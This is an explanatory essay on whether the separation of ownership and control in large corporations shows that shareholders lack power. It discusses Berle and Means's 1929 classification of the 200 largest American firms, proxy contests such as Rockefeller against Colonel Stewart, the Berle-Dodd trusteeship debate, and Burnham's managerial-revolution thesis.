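# Separation of ownership and control as evidence against shareholder power

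## What it means to say that shareholders hold power

A company has a separation of ownership and control when one group of people owns its shares and another decides what it does. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the phrase famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), a study of the largest American firms. Shareholders are commonly called a company's owners, and owners normally decide what happens to their property. A finding that shareholders do not decide what the company does therefore looks like evidence that they lack power. The strength of that evidence depends on what "power" means, and on whether "shareholders" means each of them, some of them or all of them together.

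### Shares, boards and votes

A share gives its holder a claim on the profits that the company pays out, and usually a vote. The company's factories, patents and bank accounts belong to the company itself, which is a legal person, and not to its shareholders. Means (1931) uses Henry Ford as an example in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. Ford and his family held every share in the Ford Motor Company, and he could point to factories that he "owned", but in law he owned none of them. Ownership, then, means holding shares and the claim on profits that comes with them.

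A board of directors stands between the shareholders and the business. The most cited rule is from Delaware, a leading state for registering American companies. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Every American state has an equivalent, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. Directors must be human beings, but they need not own shares, and by default they set their own pay. From here on, "management" means both the work of running the firm and the people who do it.

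Shareholders vote on only a few matters, the most important of which is the election of directors. Under section 211 of the Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*, and the sections that follow it, a company holds an election every year, and each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. By default, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so an unopposed candidate can win with very few votes. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors without giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders ordinarily need cause. In 1988 the Delaware Court of Chancery remarked in *Roven v. Cotter* that the statute's rules on electing directors went back to the beginning of the state's corporation law, while its rule on removing them was recent.

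Shareholders also vote on mergers, changes to the charter and the sale of substantially all the assets. In *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware explains that some major transactions need both the board's approval and the shareholders' consent. Shareholders can usually block such a deal, but they usually cannot start one.

Few shareholders attend the meeting, and most who vote do so by proxy, authorising someone else to vote their shares. Means thought the proxy was decisive. A small shareholder could not vote at all, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy in favour of a committee picked by the management. Since that committee then elected the directors, managers could "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

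Directors do not have to take orders from shareholders once in office. The English Court of Appeal upheld this in *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906). A shareholder named McDiarmid wanted the company to sell its business, and a majority of the votes at a general meeting backed him, but the directors opposed the sale and refused to carry it out. The company's articles, its founding rules, gave the power of management to the board, and only a three-fourths vote could remove a director, as Quimbee's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co. Ltd. v Cuninghame* records. An "extraordinary" resolution could also limit the board's authority, but LawBhoomi's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co Ltd v Cuninghame* notes that no article let an ordinary majority give binding directions. The court held that the directors were not the shareholders' agents and could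 ignore the vote.

A bare majority of shareholders in Delaware would be in a stronger position in the same dispute. It could not order the sale, but under the default rules it could remove the directors and elect others who favoured the sale. Perhaps for that reason, American lawyers use the word "agent" more freely. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practitioners, calls directors agents for the stockholders directly after citing the rule that directors, not stockholders, manage the company. "Agents" here refers to a duty to serve the shareholders' interests, which is different from a duty to obey them. Neither jurisdiction generally requires directors to obey shareholders.

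### Four tests of power

The law determines who may vote and who may manage, but who holds power is a question of fact. Writers have used at least four tests to answer it, often switching between them without noticing.

Means judged control by who can in fact choose and remove the board, which can be called the selection test. He defined control as the actual power to select the directors, or a majority of them, whether by commanding the votes or by pressuring those who do. He also counted the power to dictate the firm's main decisions to management, as when a bank sets the policy of a company deeply in debt to it. Researchers can often apply the selection test using public records. Its weakness, as McDiarmid discovered, is that people who elect a board may still fail to get what they want from it.

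That points to a conflict test: who prevails when shareholders and managers want different things? The idea behind it comes from political science. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, published in 1957, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He gave the amount of power a simple measure:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

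Here w is the means that A uses and x is the response. Suppose a board would raise the dividend with probability 0.7 whether or not shareholders petitioned for it. Then M is zero, and the shareholders have no power over the dividend by petitioning. If a threat to vote against the directors raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the shareholders would have power of 0.2 by that means over that one decision. Dahl's example of M at zero is a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, which they all do anyway.

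Nobody observes both probabilities for the same board on the same day. Open disagreement is the best substitute, because it shows what the board would have done if left alone. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, went further and made conflict a condition of power. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. The man obeys, but he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have halted even if the sentry had no gun, so the sentry has exercised no power over him. By the same reasoning, shareholders exercise no power over a manager who pursues profit out of professional pride, even though they gain from it.

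Bachrach and Baratz also describe how counting victories can mislead. If a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, their enactment does not show that he has power over Congress. Managers win most shareholder votes, but before treating this as evidence of managerial power, one would want to know which plans they dropped because they expected to lose the vote.

An agenda test examines this earlier stage, when someone decides which questions will be put to a decision at all. Bachrach and Baratz had raised the issue in a 1962 essay, *Two Faces of Power*, and by 1963 they were calling the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues "nondecision-making". In Delaware, for example, only the board, or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws, may call a special meeting of shareholders, and a merger that the directors dislike will not normally reach a shareholder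 vote. Many readers took the agenda argument as a refutation of Dahl. Baldwin, a political scientist, argues that the dispute had little or nothing to do with the concept in Dahl's 1957 article. The article supports him in one respect, because it contains an agenda puzzle set in a company. The president of the XYZ Corporation announces policies and his top officials comply at once, but an investigation shows that every one of those policies first came to him from the head of the sales department.

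Under the benefit test, shareholders hold power if the results serve their interests. This test is the easiest to apply, since share prices and dividends are public, but also the easiest to misuse, since people can benefit from power they don't hold. Means gave the example of a child who owns a business. The child has very important interests in the firm and almost no power over it, while the child's guardian may have very great power and little interest. If the guardian is honest and able, the business prospers and the child grows rich without running any of it. Lukes (2012), in an encyclopedia entry on power, calls the guardian's kind of power beneficent and gives parents and teachers as examples of people who are supposed to use it. One would thus expect a rising share price whether shareholders are in charge or managers are in charge and serve them well.

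Some theorists build this caution into their definition of power. Who Rules America's *Studying power* quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong, who limited power to "intended and foreseen" effects to exclude accidental success. But the line between power and good fortune is disputed. *Power and luck* (2012), by Lukes and Haglund, examines a rational-choice account of power that is presented as purely analytic. The paper objects that this account carries a moral and political viewpoint like any other, and that using it closes off questions worth asking. The objection has some force here, because if the law, the tax system and business customs all steer managers towards shareholders' interests, it is fair to ask who arranged them that way. But that question is about power over the rules, and answering it would not show that a shareholder who merely benefits from those rules controls the business.

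### Each shareholder, some shareholder, all of them together

"Shareholders have power" can mean that each shareholder has some, that at least one does, or that they have it collectively. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If one family holds 51 per cent of the votes, it has a great deal of power, and the holders of the other 49 per cent may have almost none. Means observed that the separation of ownership and control is nearly complete for such a minority, though the two are combined for the majority. Evidence that small investors are helpless therefore does not rule out that at least one shareholder has power, and the existence of a powerful founder does not show that each shareholder has some.

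The third claim is the hardest to assess because it raises the question of whether shareholders who could act together have power while they do nothing. If a company's million shares are spread evenly among 10,000 people, each person casts 0.01 per cent of the votes and, on Dahl's measure, has almost no power over the choice of directors. Yet any 5,001 of them, voting together, can remove the board, provided the directors' terms are not staggered.

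Philosophers have treated this as a general problem, and *Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman, 1972) is an early reference point for the power of groups. Peter Morriss later stressed the distinction between having an ability and having the opportunity to use it. Scattered shareholders have the votes but may lack the opportunity to use them, because someone has to find the other holders, write to them, win them over and pay for it all. Means pointed out that the two sides do not bear these costs equally, because those in control can charge the cost of their defence to the company.

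One answer is that holding a pivotal position is enough to have power. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Lukes quotes in *Power: A Radical View*, held that occupying such a position matters more than whether one makes great decisions in it. But Mills had in mind people who could act if they chose to, and none of the 10,000 can choose whether the other 5,000 join her. A better argument for latent power rests on the managers' expectations. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* sets out the political version, in which leaders fit policy to what they think voters will accept, so even citizens who do nothing have indirect influence. But Bachrach and Baratz warn that a farmer who sells a thousandth of one per cent of the wheat supply is also "taken into account" by the market. If that counts as power, everyone has it and the word is useless.

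A position between these views is possible, because shareholders do sometimes revolt. Means records that in 1929 a minority group expelled the managers of the Childs restaurant chain. Managers are in danger only when they behave badly enough that someone finds it worthwhile to organise the other shareholders. Scattered shareholders therefore have real power to end a disaster, but little say over ordinary policy. Finding the threshold at which they will act requires evidence, and it varies with the cost of gathering votes.

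### If owners do not control, managers may not either

Showing that the owners do not control a firm does not show that the managers do. Means himself distinguished ownership, control and management because the people with the major powers might be neither owners nor managers. When a firm is close to failure, a committee of its bondholders may be in control. Governments tax and police firms, and suppliers and customers have some power over them too. Means used the term "joint control" for cases where groups with very different interests each had to reckon with the other, and he suspected that such cases were more common than his own figures showed. In his conclusion he compared control to sovereignty, which many parties may hold in different degrees.

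Market competition can also limit managers' power. A manager in a fiercely competitive trade may choose the board, win every dispute and set every agenda, and still have only one price at which the firm can survive. The economist Edward Herman later emphasized such constraints. To show that managers have power, one needs evidence about the managers themselves, not just evidence that shareholders are weak. An example would be a conflict in which the managers had a real choice and got their way.

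Power can also belong to a group, a role or an office. Dahl counted all three as actors alongside individuals, and John Kenneth Galbraith later argued that in the large firm power had passed to the organization. If engineers decide what is feasible, accountants what is affordable and lawyers what is permissible, and the chief executive signs the only plan they all accept, then the firm has made a decision, but perhaps no one in it could have made a different one. Means found something similar when he tried to classify real companies. He wrote that in many of them the management itself would be puzzled to answer the question "Who is in control?"

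## Berle and Means count who controls the largest firms, 1929 to 1932

Worries about hired managers are much older than Berle and Means. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that company directors, who manage other people's money, are unlikely to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. In EBSCO's paraphrase of Smith, directors gain nothing from extra care and bear none of the losses from poor management. Karl Marx, in the third volume of *Capital* (1894), thought the joint-stock company had turned the working capitalist into a manager of other people's capital and the owner into a mere supplier of money. The American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote *Absentee Ownership* (1923) and speculated that engineers, who knew how to run the factories, could take them over from the financiers. None of these writers had counted how many large companies lacked a controlling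 owner.

### Interest, power and action

In his 1931 article, Means defined ownership as having an interest in an enterprise, control as having power over it, and management as acting for it. Someone can own a business without doing anything, but it is hard to call a person who never acts a manager. An owner who hires a manager or gives him an order is, to that extent, managing the business.

In the chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* of their 1932 book, Berle and Means trace how these three functions separated. Before the industrial revolution, the owner-worker performed all three, as most farmers still did. The typical nineteenth-century owner kept the interest and the power but hired others to manage. In the large corporation, the shareholder had lost the power as well and had only a set of claims. An owner who hires a manager still has control if he can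 replace that manager, so Means needed to find out who could replace the managers.

### Five types of control

Means sorted companies into five types. In the first, one person or a small group owns nearly all the shares, as the Ford family did. In the second, someone owns a majority. In the third, a legal device lets someone who has paid for much less than half of the company vote a majority of the shares. In all three, control comes from a legal right to cast most of the votes. In the remaining two, minority control and management control, it depends on the other shareholders being scattered.

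Among the very large companies, the most important legal device was the pyramid. Someone buys just over half the shares of a company that holds just over half the shares of another, and so on down to a company that runs trains or power stations. With 51 per cent at each step, the person at the top has an interest of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent, in the second company, 13 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth, but can choose the board of every one. Borrowing makes the interest shrink faster. If each company in the chain raises half its capital from bondholders, who have no vote, the fraction at each step falls from 0.51 to 0.255. The person at the top has then put up less than half of one per cent of the fourth company's capital:

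0.255 × 0.255 × 0.255 × 0.255 ≈ 0.004

The Van Sweringen brothers assembled a railroad system this way. Means calculated that at the beginning of 1930 an investment of less than $20 million controlled eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion. The brothers' money made up 51 per cent of the capital of the General Securities Corporation at the top of the pyramid, 8 per cent of the Alleghany Corporation, 4 per cent of the Chesapeake Corporation, less than 1 per cent of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of one per cent of the Hocking Valley Railway at the bottom. They held Alleghany through a large minority stake, so their control depended partly on other shareholders staying passive.

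Nonvoting stock produced a similar result within a single company, the car maker Dodge Brothers. Four-fifths of the common stock it issued in 1925, and all of its preferred stock, carried no vote for directors. The investment bank Dillon, Read and Company owned 250,001 voting shares, just over half of them, which gave it legal control of a company worth $130 million for less than $2.25 million. The New York Stock Exchange then refused to list new issues of nonvoting common stock. Means thought this would stop such stock from spreading in the near future, though technology founders later revived it.

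A voting trust completely separates control from ownership. Shareholders transfer their votes to trustees for a number of years and receive certificates that entitle them to any dividends the directors declare. The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers used one when they organised the $90 million Pennroad Corporation and offered the certificates to the railroad's shareholders. The buyers supplied the capital but could not control Pennroad, even if they all agreed.

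### How managers choose their own successors

Under minority control, someone with less than half the votes attracts enough proxies from scattered shareholders to form a majority. Under management control, no shareholder has a large enough block to do this, and the managers collect the proxies themselves.

Suppose a company has a million shares and its largest holder owns 3,000. Before the annual meeting, the managers pick a proxy committee, and the company sends every shareholder a form authorising the committee to vote their shares. Holders of 390,000 shares throw the form away. Holders of another 10,000 come to the meeting and vote as they like. The rest sign, and the committee casts 600,000 votes for the managers' preferred directors. Those directors keep the managers in their jobs, and next year the managers pick another committee. The managers can do this without owning any shares or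 breaking any rules.

The sequence works only if no rival can collect proxies too. A shareholder with 150,000 shares in the same company could write to the others, pay for the campaign and begin with a quarter as many votes as the committee got. A shareholder with 3,000 would pay the same costs but receive only a tiny part of any gain. Means therefore considered management control fairly secure when shares were widely spread, even though it had no legal foundation.

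The Pennsylvania Railroad had the most widely dispersed shareholding. A committee of the House of Representatives had traced significant holdings in the names of brokers and nominees back to the real owners, so Means had unusually good figures for the end of 1929. The largest holder, an employees' provident and loan association, had 0.34 per cent of the shares. The second largest had 0.20 per cent, and the top twenty together had 2.7 per cent. Only 236 holders had more than 500 shares each. No director or officer owned as much as a tenth of one per cent, and the directors together could not have held more than 0.7 per cent. The twenty largest holders together would still have needed more than five million additional shares for a majority.

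At both American Telephone and Telegraph, the country's largest utility, and United States Steel, its largest industrial company, the largest shareholder owned less than one per cent of the stock.

### Sorting 200 firms

Means applied his five types to the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. These were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms, and together they owned nearly half the assets of all nonfinancial corporations. He classed a company as private if a compact group seemed to own at least 80 per cent of it, and as majority-owned if the group had between 50 and 80 per cent. He drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 per cent, though he counted a few smaller holdings as controlling. No company in his management class had a dominant holder known to own more than 5 per cent. When the dominant holding was between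 5 and 20 per cent, he usually treated the firm as jointly controlled and, in the final count, counted it as half minority-controlled and half management-controlled.

Means had reasonably definite and reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he pieced together information from manuals and newspaper reports. He put the United States Rubber Company under minority control because one paper reported that the du Pont family held 14 per cent of the votes, others reported that the family had formed a company to hold its shares, and a du Pont director had become president. For some of the doubtful cases he relied on "street knowledge". The railroad figures were the best. When the House committee published its study, Means compared it with his own earlier classification and found that he had made almost no mistakes, but he had no such check on the industrial firms.

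| Type of ultimate control | Share of the 200 firms | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the managers | 44% | 58% |
| Control through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Control by a minority holder | 23% | 14% |
| Control by a majority holder | 5% | 2% |
| Private company | 6% | 4% |
| Receivership | 1% | close to zero |

Means added the first two rows together and concluded that people with little or no ownership controlled 65 per cent of the companies and 80 per cent of their wealth, while groups owning at least half the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth. The separation was greatest in railroads and utilities. Among industrial firms, 54 per cent of companies were controlled by management or through a legal device.

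The second row belongs with the rows below it as evidence of shareholder power. Dillon Read and the Van Sweringens had put up little of the money, but they chose the boards through shares they owned, Dillon Read in Dodge Brothers and the Van Sweringens at the top of their pyramid. With that row included, firms controlled by a shareholder make up 55 per cent of the firms and 42 per cent of the wealth. These figures are slightly too high, because trustees who owned nothing ran a few of the utilities. Still, the table supports the conclusion that most of the companies had a controlling shareholder, even though most of the money invested in them gave its owners no control.

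Direct evidence also supports less of the management row than its size suggests. Cheffins (2019), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, found that only 21 of the 88 firms listed as management-controlled in the 1932 book were there because of direct evidence that nobody held 20 per cent. Some of the others were doubtful cases that Berle and Means presumed to belong to management. The rest had a dominant shareholder, but it was another corporation that was itself under management control. If railroad A has a controlling stake in railroad B, A's managers choose B's board, and they do so as the representatives of a shareholder. B's own managers therefore don't control it, even though it is reasonable to say that no individual investor does either.

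According to Cheffins, Berle wrote in 1959 that shareholders had usually held "working control" of large enterprises in 1929, and that management control had become the norm since then. A government recount in 1940 also found dominant shareholders in most of the 200 largest firms. The book therefore predicted who would control large firms more accurately than it described who controlled them at the time.

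### Rockefeller against Colonel Stewart

The count indicates who was in a position to choose the board, but it takes an actual dispute to show who would win if managers resisted. Means described one such dispute in detail. John D. Rockefeller Jr., with his family and charitable institutions, held 14.5 per cent of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had substantially controlled it for years. The chairman, Colonel Stewart, was the driving force behind much of its business. Rockefeller disapproved of certain transactions that had been discussed publicly under President Harding, and asked Stewart to resign. Stewart refused and did not let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery at the next election of directors.

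Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at his own considerable expense and hired eminent lawyers to guard against technical mistakes. Stewart had the full support of the board and courted the 16,000 employees who owned stock. During the contest, the company declared a 50 per cent stock dividend, which may have barely changed the value of shareholders' holdings but could put them in a good mood. Four days before the vote, one side reportedly claimed a majority of the votes and the other a majority of the stockholders. In March 1929 Rockefeller won with 65 per cent of the votes cast, 5,519,210 to 2,954,986, and Stewart left the company.

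The shareholder won on the conflict test. Rockefeller's request had no effect, so his power lay in his ability to win an election. His own shares accounted for about 1.35 million of his votes, but he would have beaten Stewart by more than a million without them. Several thousand other shareholders sided with him once somebody had asked them and given them an alternative. This is evidence that shareholders had power as a body, as long as someone as rich as Rockefeller was willing to organise them. Means doubted that a man with less money and prestige could have kept control with 15 per cent, and thought the case probably marked the boundary between minority and management control.

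Other contests from those years went differently. When the managers of Baltimore's gas and electric company noticed a growing minority interest, they set up a voting trust, broke up the minority and ended the trust after a year, when they no longer needed it. At Youngstown Sheet and Tube, a group led by the financier Cyrus Eaton built up a stake. The managers seem to have preferred a merger with Bethlehem Steel, which would have ended the company's independence, to working under Eaton. These cases show that managers who firmly controlled the proxy machinery still had to watch for large buyers. But Means chose them because they illustrated his types, so they can't be used to estimate how often shareholders won.

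### From small stakes to managerial power

Some readers drew conclusions about power directly from the size of shareholdings. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), called Berle and Means's book the best account he knew of oligarchy in business corporations. He noted that the directors of United States Steel together owned only 1.4 per cent of its stock, yet concluded that they held all the economic power. The figure supports the narrower claim that the directors did not owe their seats to their own shares, but it cannot show whether they could defy a banker, a large customer or an angry body of shareholders.

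Berle and Means had a further reason for concern, which was that those in control would profit from acting against the owners. *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* explains this with an example. A man who owns 60 per cent of a company sells it some property and makes a million dollars on the deal at the company's expense. As a shareholder he bears $600,000 of the loss, so he is $400,000 better off and the other shareholders pay. If he owns a fraction s of the stock and the company loses as much as he gains, his net gain is:

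net gain = $1,000,000 × (1 − s)

For a director with 0.7 per cent of the shares, the same deal is worth $993,000, so the temptation grows as the stake shrinks. But the man in the example is a majority shareholder, so the danger comes from anyone having control over other people's money. Berle and Means also recognised that managers might want prestige or take pride in their work. A manager who seeks prestige may serve the owners well when people measure success by profit.

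George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this part of the thesis at a 1982 conference for the book's fiftieth anniversary. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, describes how they compared Means's classification with three sets of data on executives' pay from the 1920s and 1930s. If managers in control were enriching themselves, they should have earned more than managers who answered to a large shareholder. After allowing for company size, Stigler and Friedland found no relation between pay and type of control. They ran five similar regressions on profits, and the type of control made a significant difference in only one.

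These results are evidence against managers systematically enriching themselves, at least through salaries. They are weaker evidence about who had power, since managers in control may still serve shareholders well. If Means misclassified many firms, comparing the classes will also tend to understate any real difference between them. Direct evidence supported his classification of only about a quarter of the firms he put in the management class.

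Robert Hessen, a fellow of the Hoover Institution, made a different criticism at the same conference. Large partnerships had long had investors who left the business to managers, so he saw separation as a normal feature of group enterprise and no justification for regulation. Bratton reports that Means dismissed this criticism, replying that the book had never claimed that management-controlled firms were inefficient and that its more important finding was how much of the economy a few giant firms had come to control. Hessen was right that investors often choose to delegate, but a partner who knows the managing partners and agrees to their terms is in a different position from a railroad shareholder whose only practical choice is to sign the proxy or throw it away.

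### Whom should managers serve?

Courts might still restrain managers whom shareholders could not direct. In their chapter on the legal position of management, Berle and Means called the law the only enforceable safeguard a security holder had. It required managers to attend to the business, be loyal to the corporation and use reasonable prudence. But most courts held that directors owed these duties to the corporation and not to its individual shareholders, which left a large gap in the protection. If a company struck oil, for example, a director could buy shares from someone who had not heard the news and keep the profit, because the company itself had lost nothing.

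Berle wanted to close such gaps by treating managers' powers as held in trust for the shareholders. In a 1931 article he argued that courts should test every corporate act twice, first under the technical rules on whether the power existed and had been properly used, and then under fairness rules like those that bind a trustee. *Who Is Adolf Berle, Jr. And Why Is Vice Chancellor Laster Quoting Him?* (2014) reports that a Delaware judge cited this passage in an October 2014 decision.

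In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, the law professor E. Merrick Dodd (1932) agreed that managers should not use their position to enrich themselves, but objected to making shareholders the sole beneficiaries. He argued that the law permits and encourages business because it serves the community, and that the public increasingly expected companies to give workers some economic security and treat customers fairly. An owner who ran his own firm could choose to meet those expectations. Dodd thought shareholders who had never seen the factory were very unlikely to develop a spirit of public service, so if business was to become a profession, the managers would have to make it one.

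Dodd's main evidence came from Owen D. Young, an executive at General Electric, who had asked whether he was an attorney for the investors or a trustee of an institution. Young thought he had obligations to fifty-odd thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, the customers and the general public. To justify this in law, Dodd relied on the old doctrine that a corporation is a person distinct from its members. If managers serve that person, and it may have a sense of social responsibility as other people in business do, they can spend some of its money on causes such as unemployment relief without betraying a trust.

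Dodd saw that this view was convenient for managers. If they were only the investors' attorneys, someone else would have to protect the workers and consumers who needed it, so managers who wanted to keep their powers had a reason to present themselves as guardians of everybody. He also conceded that serving groups with conflicting interests might be impossible and might give managers dangerous powers. He claimed only that the law did not forbid managers to try.

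Berle replied in the same journal that nobody had yet devised a way to enforce managers' supposed duties to workers or the public. He accepted much of Dodd's economics and had made similar arguments himself. But he argued that if the courts relaxed the duty to shareholders before these other duties could be enforced, managers would answer to no one. He expected them to use that freedom to press their own claims on the company's wealth. He also thought that shareholders were not a small privileged class, since at least half the population had a stake in corporate securities, counting families and people who depended on life insurance and savings banks.

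The two men disagreed about what managers ought to do with their power, but neither proposed that shareholders take over running companies. Both also thought that what courts would enforce mattered a great deal. A right to sue gives shareholders some power even when they cannot choose the board, but only against conduct that is already unlawful.

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, published the same year, contains both positions. Its middle parts treat managers as trustees for the shareholders, while its final chapter would have shareholders' property rights give way to a convincing system of obligations to the community, with management as a "purely neutral technocracy". Bratton attributes the contradiction to the long time the book took to write. Berle began it in the boom years, when he was on the shareholders' side, and finished it in the Depression, shortly before he joined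 Franklin Roosevelt's inner circle. In 1954 he conceded that the law had moved toward Dodd's position.

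## Burnham's claim that managers become the real owners, 1941

Berle and Means described shareholders as owners who had lost control of what they owned. James Burnham, an American philosophy professor who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, thought this was a contradiction. In *The Managerial Revolution*, Burnham (1941) argued that nobody owns a thing without controlling it, so the managers who controlled large firms were becoming their owners. He expected managers to complete this change by controlling the state, which would own industry. He thought the change had begun with the First World War and would take about fifty years.

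### Four groups in a car company

Burnham explained his theory with an imaginary car company. He reserved the word "manager" for its production managers, plant superintendents and operating executives, who organise the materials, machines and workers to build the cars. The finance-executives steer the company towards a profit by setting prices, bargaining over wages and materials, and arranging loans. They usually include its best-paid officials. The finance-capitalists are the bankers and big investors who in practice appoint the directors. They have interests in many companies and may not want this one to make money. If they also have a stake in its suppliers, for example, they can raise the price of parts and take their profit there. The stockholders hold the legal title to most of the shares and wait for dividends.

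One person can belong to all four groups, as Henry Ford once did, but Burnham thought this had become rare in important industries.

Burnham's definition of a manager is much narrower than the usual one. It leaves out chemists and engineers, whom he regarded as highly skilled workers because they do not direct production. It also leaves out most of the people who run large companies. In *The Burnhamian Revolution*, a review for the magazine Partisan Review, Macdonald (1942) noted that the operating heads of General Motors were managers under this definition but its chairman, Alfred Sloan, was not.

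Burnham drew these distinctions to ask which groups are needed to make cars. Someone has to do the production managers' work. Someone also has to decide how many cars to make and of what kind, which is part of the finance-executives' job, but that decision could follow a war plan as easily as a profit forecast. The rest of the finance-executives' work, such as getting a loan at 4 per cent rather than 5, has no effect on the car. Production could continue without the finance-capitalists and stockholders.

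Burnham used these distinctions to criticise Berle and Means. He pointed out that by "management" they mostly meant finance-executives, and that they had not studied how often banks controlled managers who looked independent. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they weaken the support he drew from their book. He reported that Berle and Means had found 65 per cent of the 200 largest firms, with 80 per cent of the assets, to be management-controlled. Means had put only 44 per cent of the firms in that class. The other 21 per cent were firms that someone controlled through a legal device, as the Van Sweringens controlled their railroads. In Burnham's own scheme the Van Sweringens would be finance-capitalists, the group he thought was losing control.

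Even the 44 per cent figure does not show that production managers had control, since the people who chose those firms' boards were mostly top executives, not plant superintendents. Burnham asserted that production managers were firmly entrenched in many of the greatest corporations, but he did not count them.

### Why he called the separation a fiction

Burnham's argument can be set out in four steps:

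1. To own something is to control access to it and to receive preferential treatment when its products are distributed.
2. A group that controls access will, within a few years, receive the preferential treatment too.
3. Control of access to industry is passing from capitalists to managers.
4. Managers will therefore receive the preferential treatment as well, and will be the owners.

Burnham supported the definition of ownership with the example of a house. The owner of a house can keep other people out, and the police will help. Nobody would call someone the owner if everyone could walk in whenever they liked. Burnham concluded that if control of a company has really separated from its ownership, ownership has moved to whoever has control, and what the shareholders still hold is a "meaningless fiction".

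The example works less well if the owner rents out the house. A landlord with a tenant on a long lease cannot walk in at will, but still owns the house and collects the rent. Burnham allowed for this by saying that an owner can give up control, temporarily through a lease or permanently through a sale. But a shareholder in a large company looks much like a landlord, since both have given up access and kept a claim on the income. The important difference is that a lease has terms and an end date, while scattered shareholders may have no practical way to get control back. Whether they do depends on votes and proxies, not on how ownership is defined.

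Burnham then softened the claim, writing that all four groups were owners to some degree because all had some preference in distribution, though most stockholders' ownership was "of a very subordinate kind". He also suggested restating the separation of ownership and control as a separation between control of access and preference in distribution. On that reading, he accepted what Berle and Means had observed but predicted that the separation could not last.

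The prediction depends on the claim that those who control access to the means of production also get preference in the distribution of what is produced. Burnham called this a matter of experience and illustrated it with the Merovingian kings of France. Their chief servants, the Mayors of the Palace, gradually took over the administration, until one of them, Charlemagne's father, made himself king. But by Burnham's own account the Merovingians lived as kings for several generations after they had become puppets, although he thought control and preference could be separated only briefly. If the comparison holds, shareholders could also collect dividends for generations after losing control.

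Control also sometimes comes without the income, even in ordinary cases. Means's guardian does not keep the profits of the child's business, because a court will punish a guardian who takes them. Burnham's rule is about groups and allows for individual exceptions, but the law of trusts covers guardians as a group. Managers might likewise control companies for decades without taking the shareholders' income, if law, custom or competition stopped them.

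Burnham relied heavily on the behaviour of the rich to support his claim that control was passing to managers. He took the phrase "Sixty Families" from Ferdinand Lundberg's book and argued that most of these families had withdrawn first from industry into finance, and then from business altogether, to yachts, casinos and charities. He admitted that statistics were hard to get. He added that by common estimates women held more than half of the big capitalists' wealth, and took it as a fact that women did not play a leading part in the economy. This is weak evidence about power, because a rich person who has withdrawn from business can still have a manager dismissed by calling a banker.

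Burnham conceded that final control in the United States still lay with the big capitalists, who intervened at key moments and could get rid of rebellious managers. In a later chapter he wrote that "the manager is never secure", because someone with ownership rights can always fire him. Large shareholders therefore still had power in 1941 by the selection test, and by the conflict test whenever they cared enough to use it, as Rockefeller had against Colonel Stewart. Managers had gained control only over everyday decisions, but Burnham expected the rest to follow.

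### Indispensable people and powerful people

Burnham expected managers to rule because production needs them and does not need capitalists. He wrote that servants who are solidly established gradually turn on their masters, especially when they realise that they can do without them. The German sociologist Max Weber had already explained what was wrong with inferring that a group will be "ruling" because it is "technically indispensable".

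In *A Marx for the Managers*, their review of Burnham's book, Mills and Gerth (1942) observed that writers were increasingly quoting Weber for the idea that history was moving towards bureaucracy. But in his essay *Bureaucracy*, which Gerth and Mills later translated, Weber refused to infer that officials were powerful from the fact that they were needed. He argued that if being indispensable were decisive, slaves should have held power wherever they did the work that free men despised, since they were at least as indispensable as modern officials.

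One reason they did not is that a necessary job does not make the person doing it necessary. Burnham half saw this. He wrote that production is impossible unless someone manages it, though "not necessarily the same individuals" who do so now. Suppose the managers of a car plant walk out, and the plant loses its owners $1 million for each day it stands idle. The loss that the managers can threaten is:

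loss = $1,000,000 × days needed to replace them

If finding and training successors takes ninety days, the managers can threaten a loss of $90 million by walking out, and will probably be taken seriously. If their deputies can take over the next morning, the managers can threaten a loss of only about $1 million, even though the plant needs management just as much. The managers must also be able to withstand the consequences of walking out. Slaves usually could not, because their masters could whip or kill them for refusing to work.

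Weber thought officials were often easy to replace, because a monarch always had people waiting for promotion and only officials with money of their own could comfortably risk dismissal. He described a bureaucracy as a machine that works for whoever controls it. An occupying army can replace a country's top officials and keep its administration running, and when Bismarck retired, he was surprised to find his ministers carrying on as if he had never mattered. This suggests that a company could keep its managers' skills while changing the people they serve.

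Burnham's best defence also comes from Weber, who thought a fully developed bureaucracy was normally very powerful because its master is an amateur facing experts. When Frederick the Great issued decrees on abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials protect this advantage with secrecy, and the Persian shah's treasury officials even kept their budgets in a secret script. Weber said this holds even when the master is a people with the right to remove officials, or a parliament that can vote a government out.

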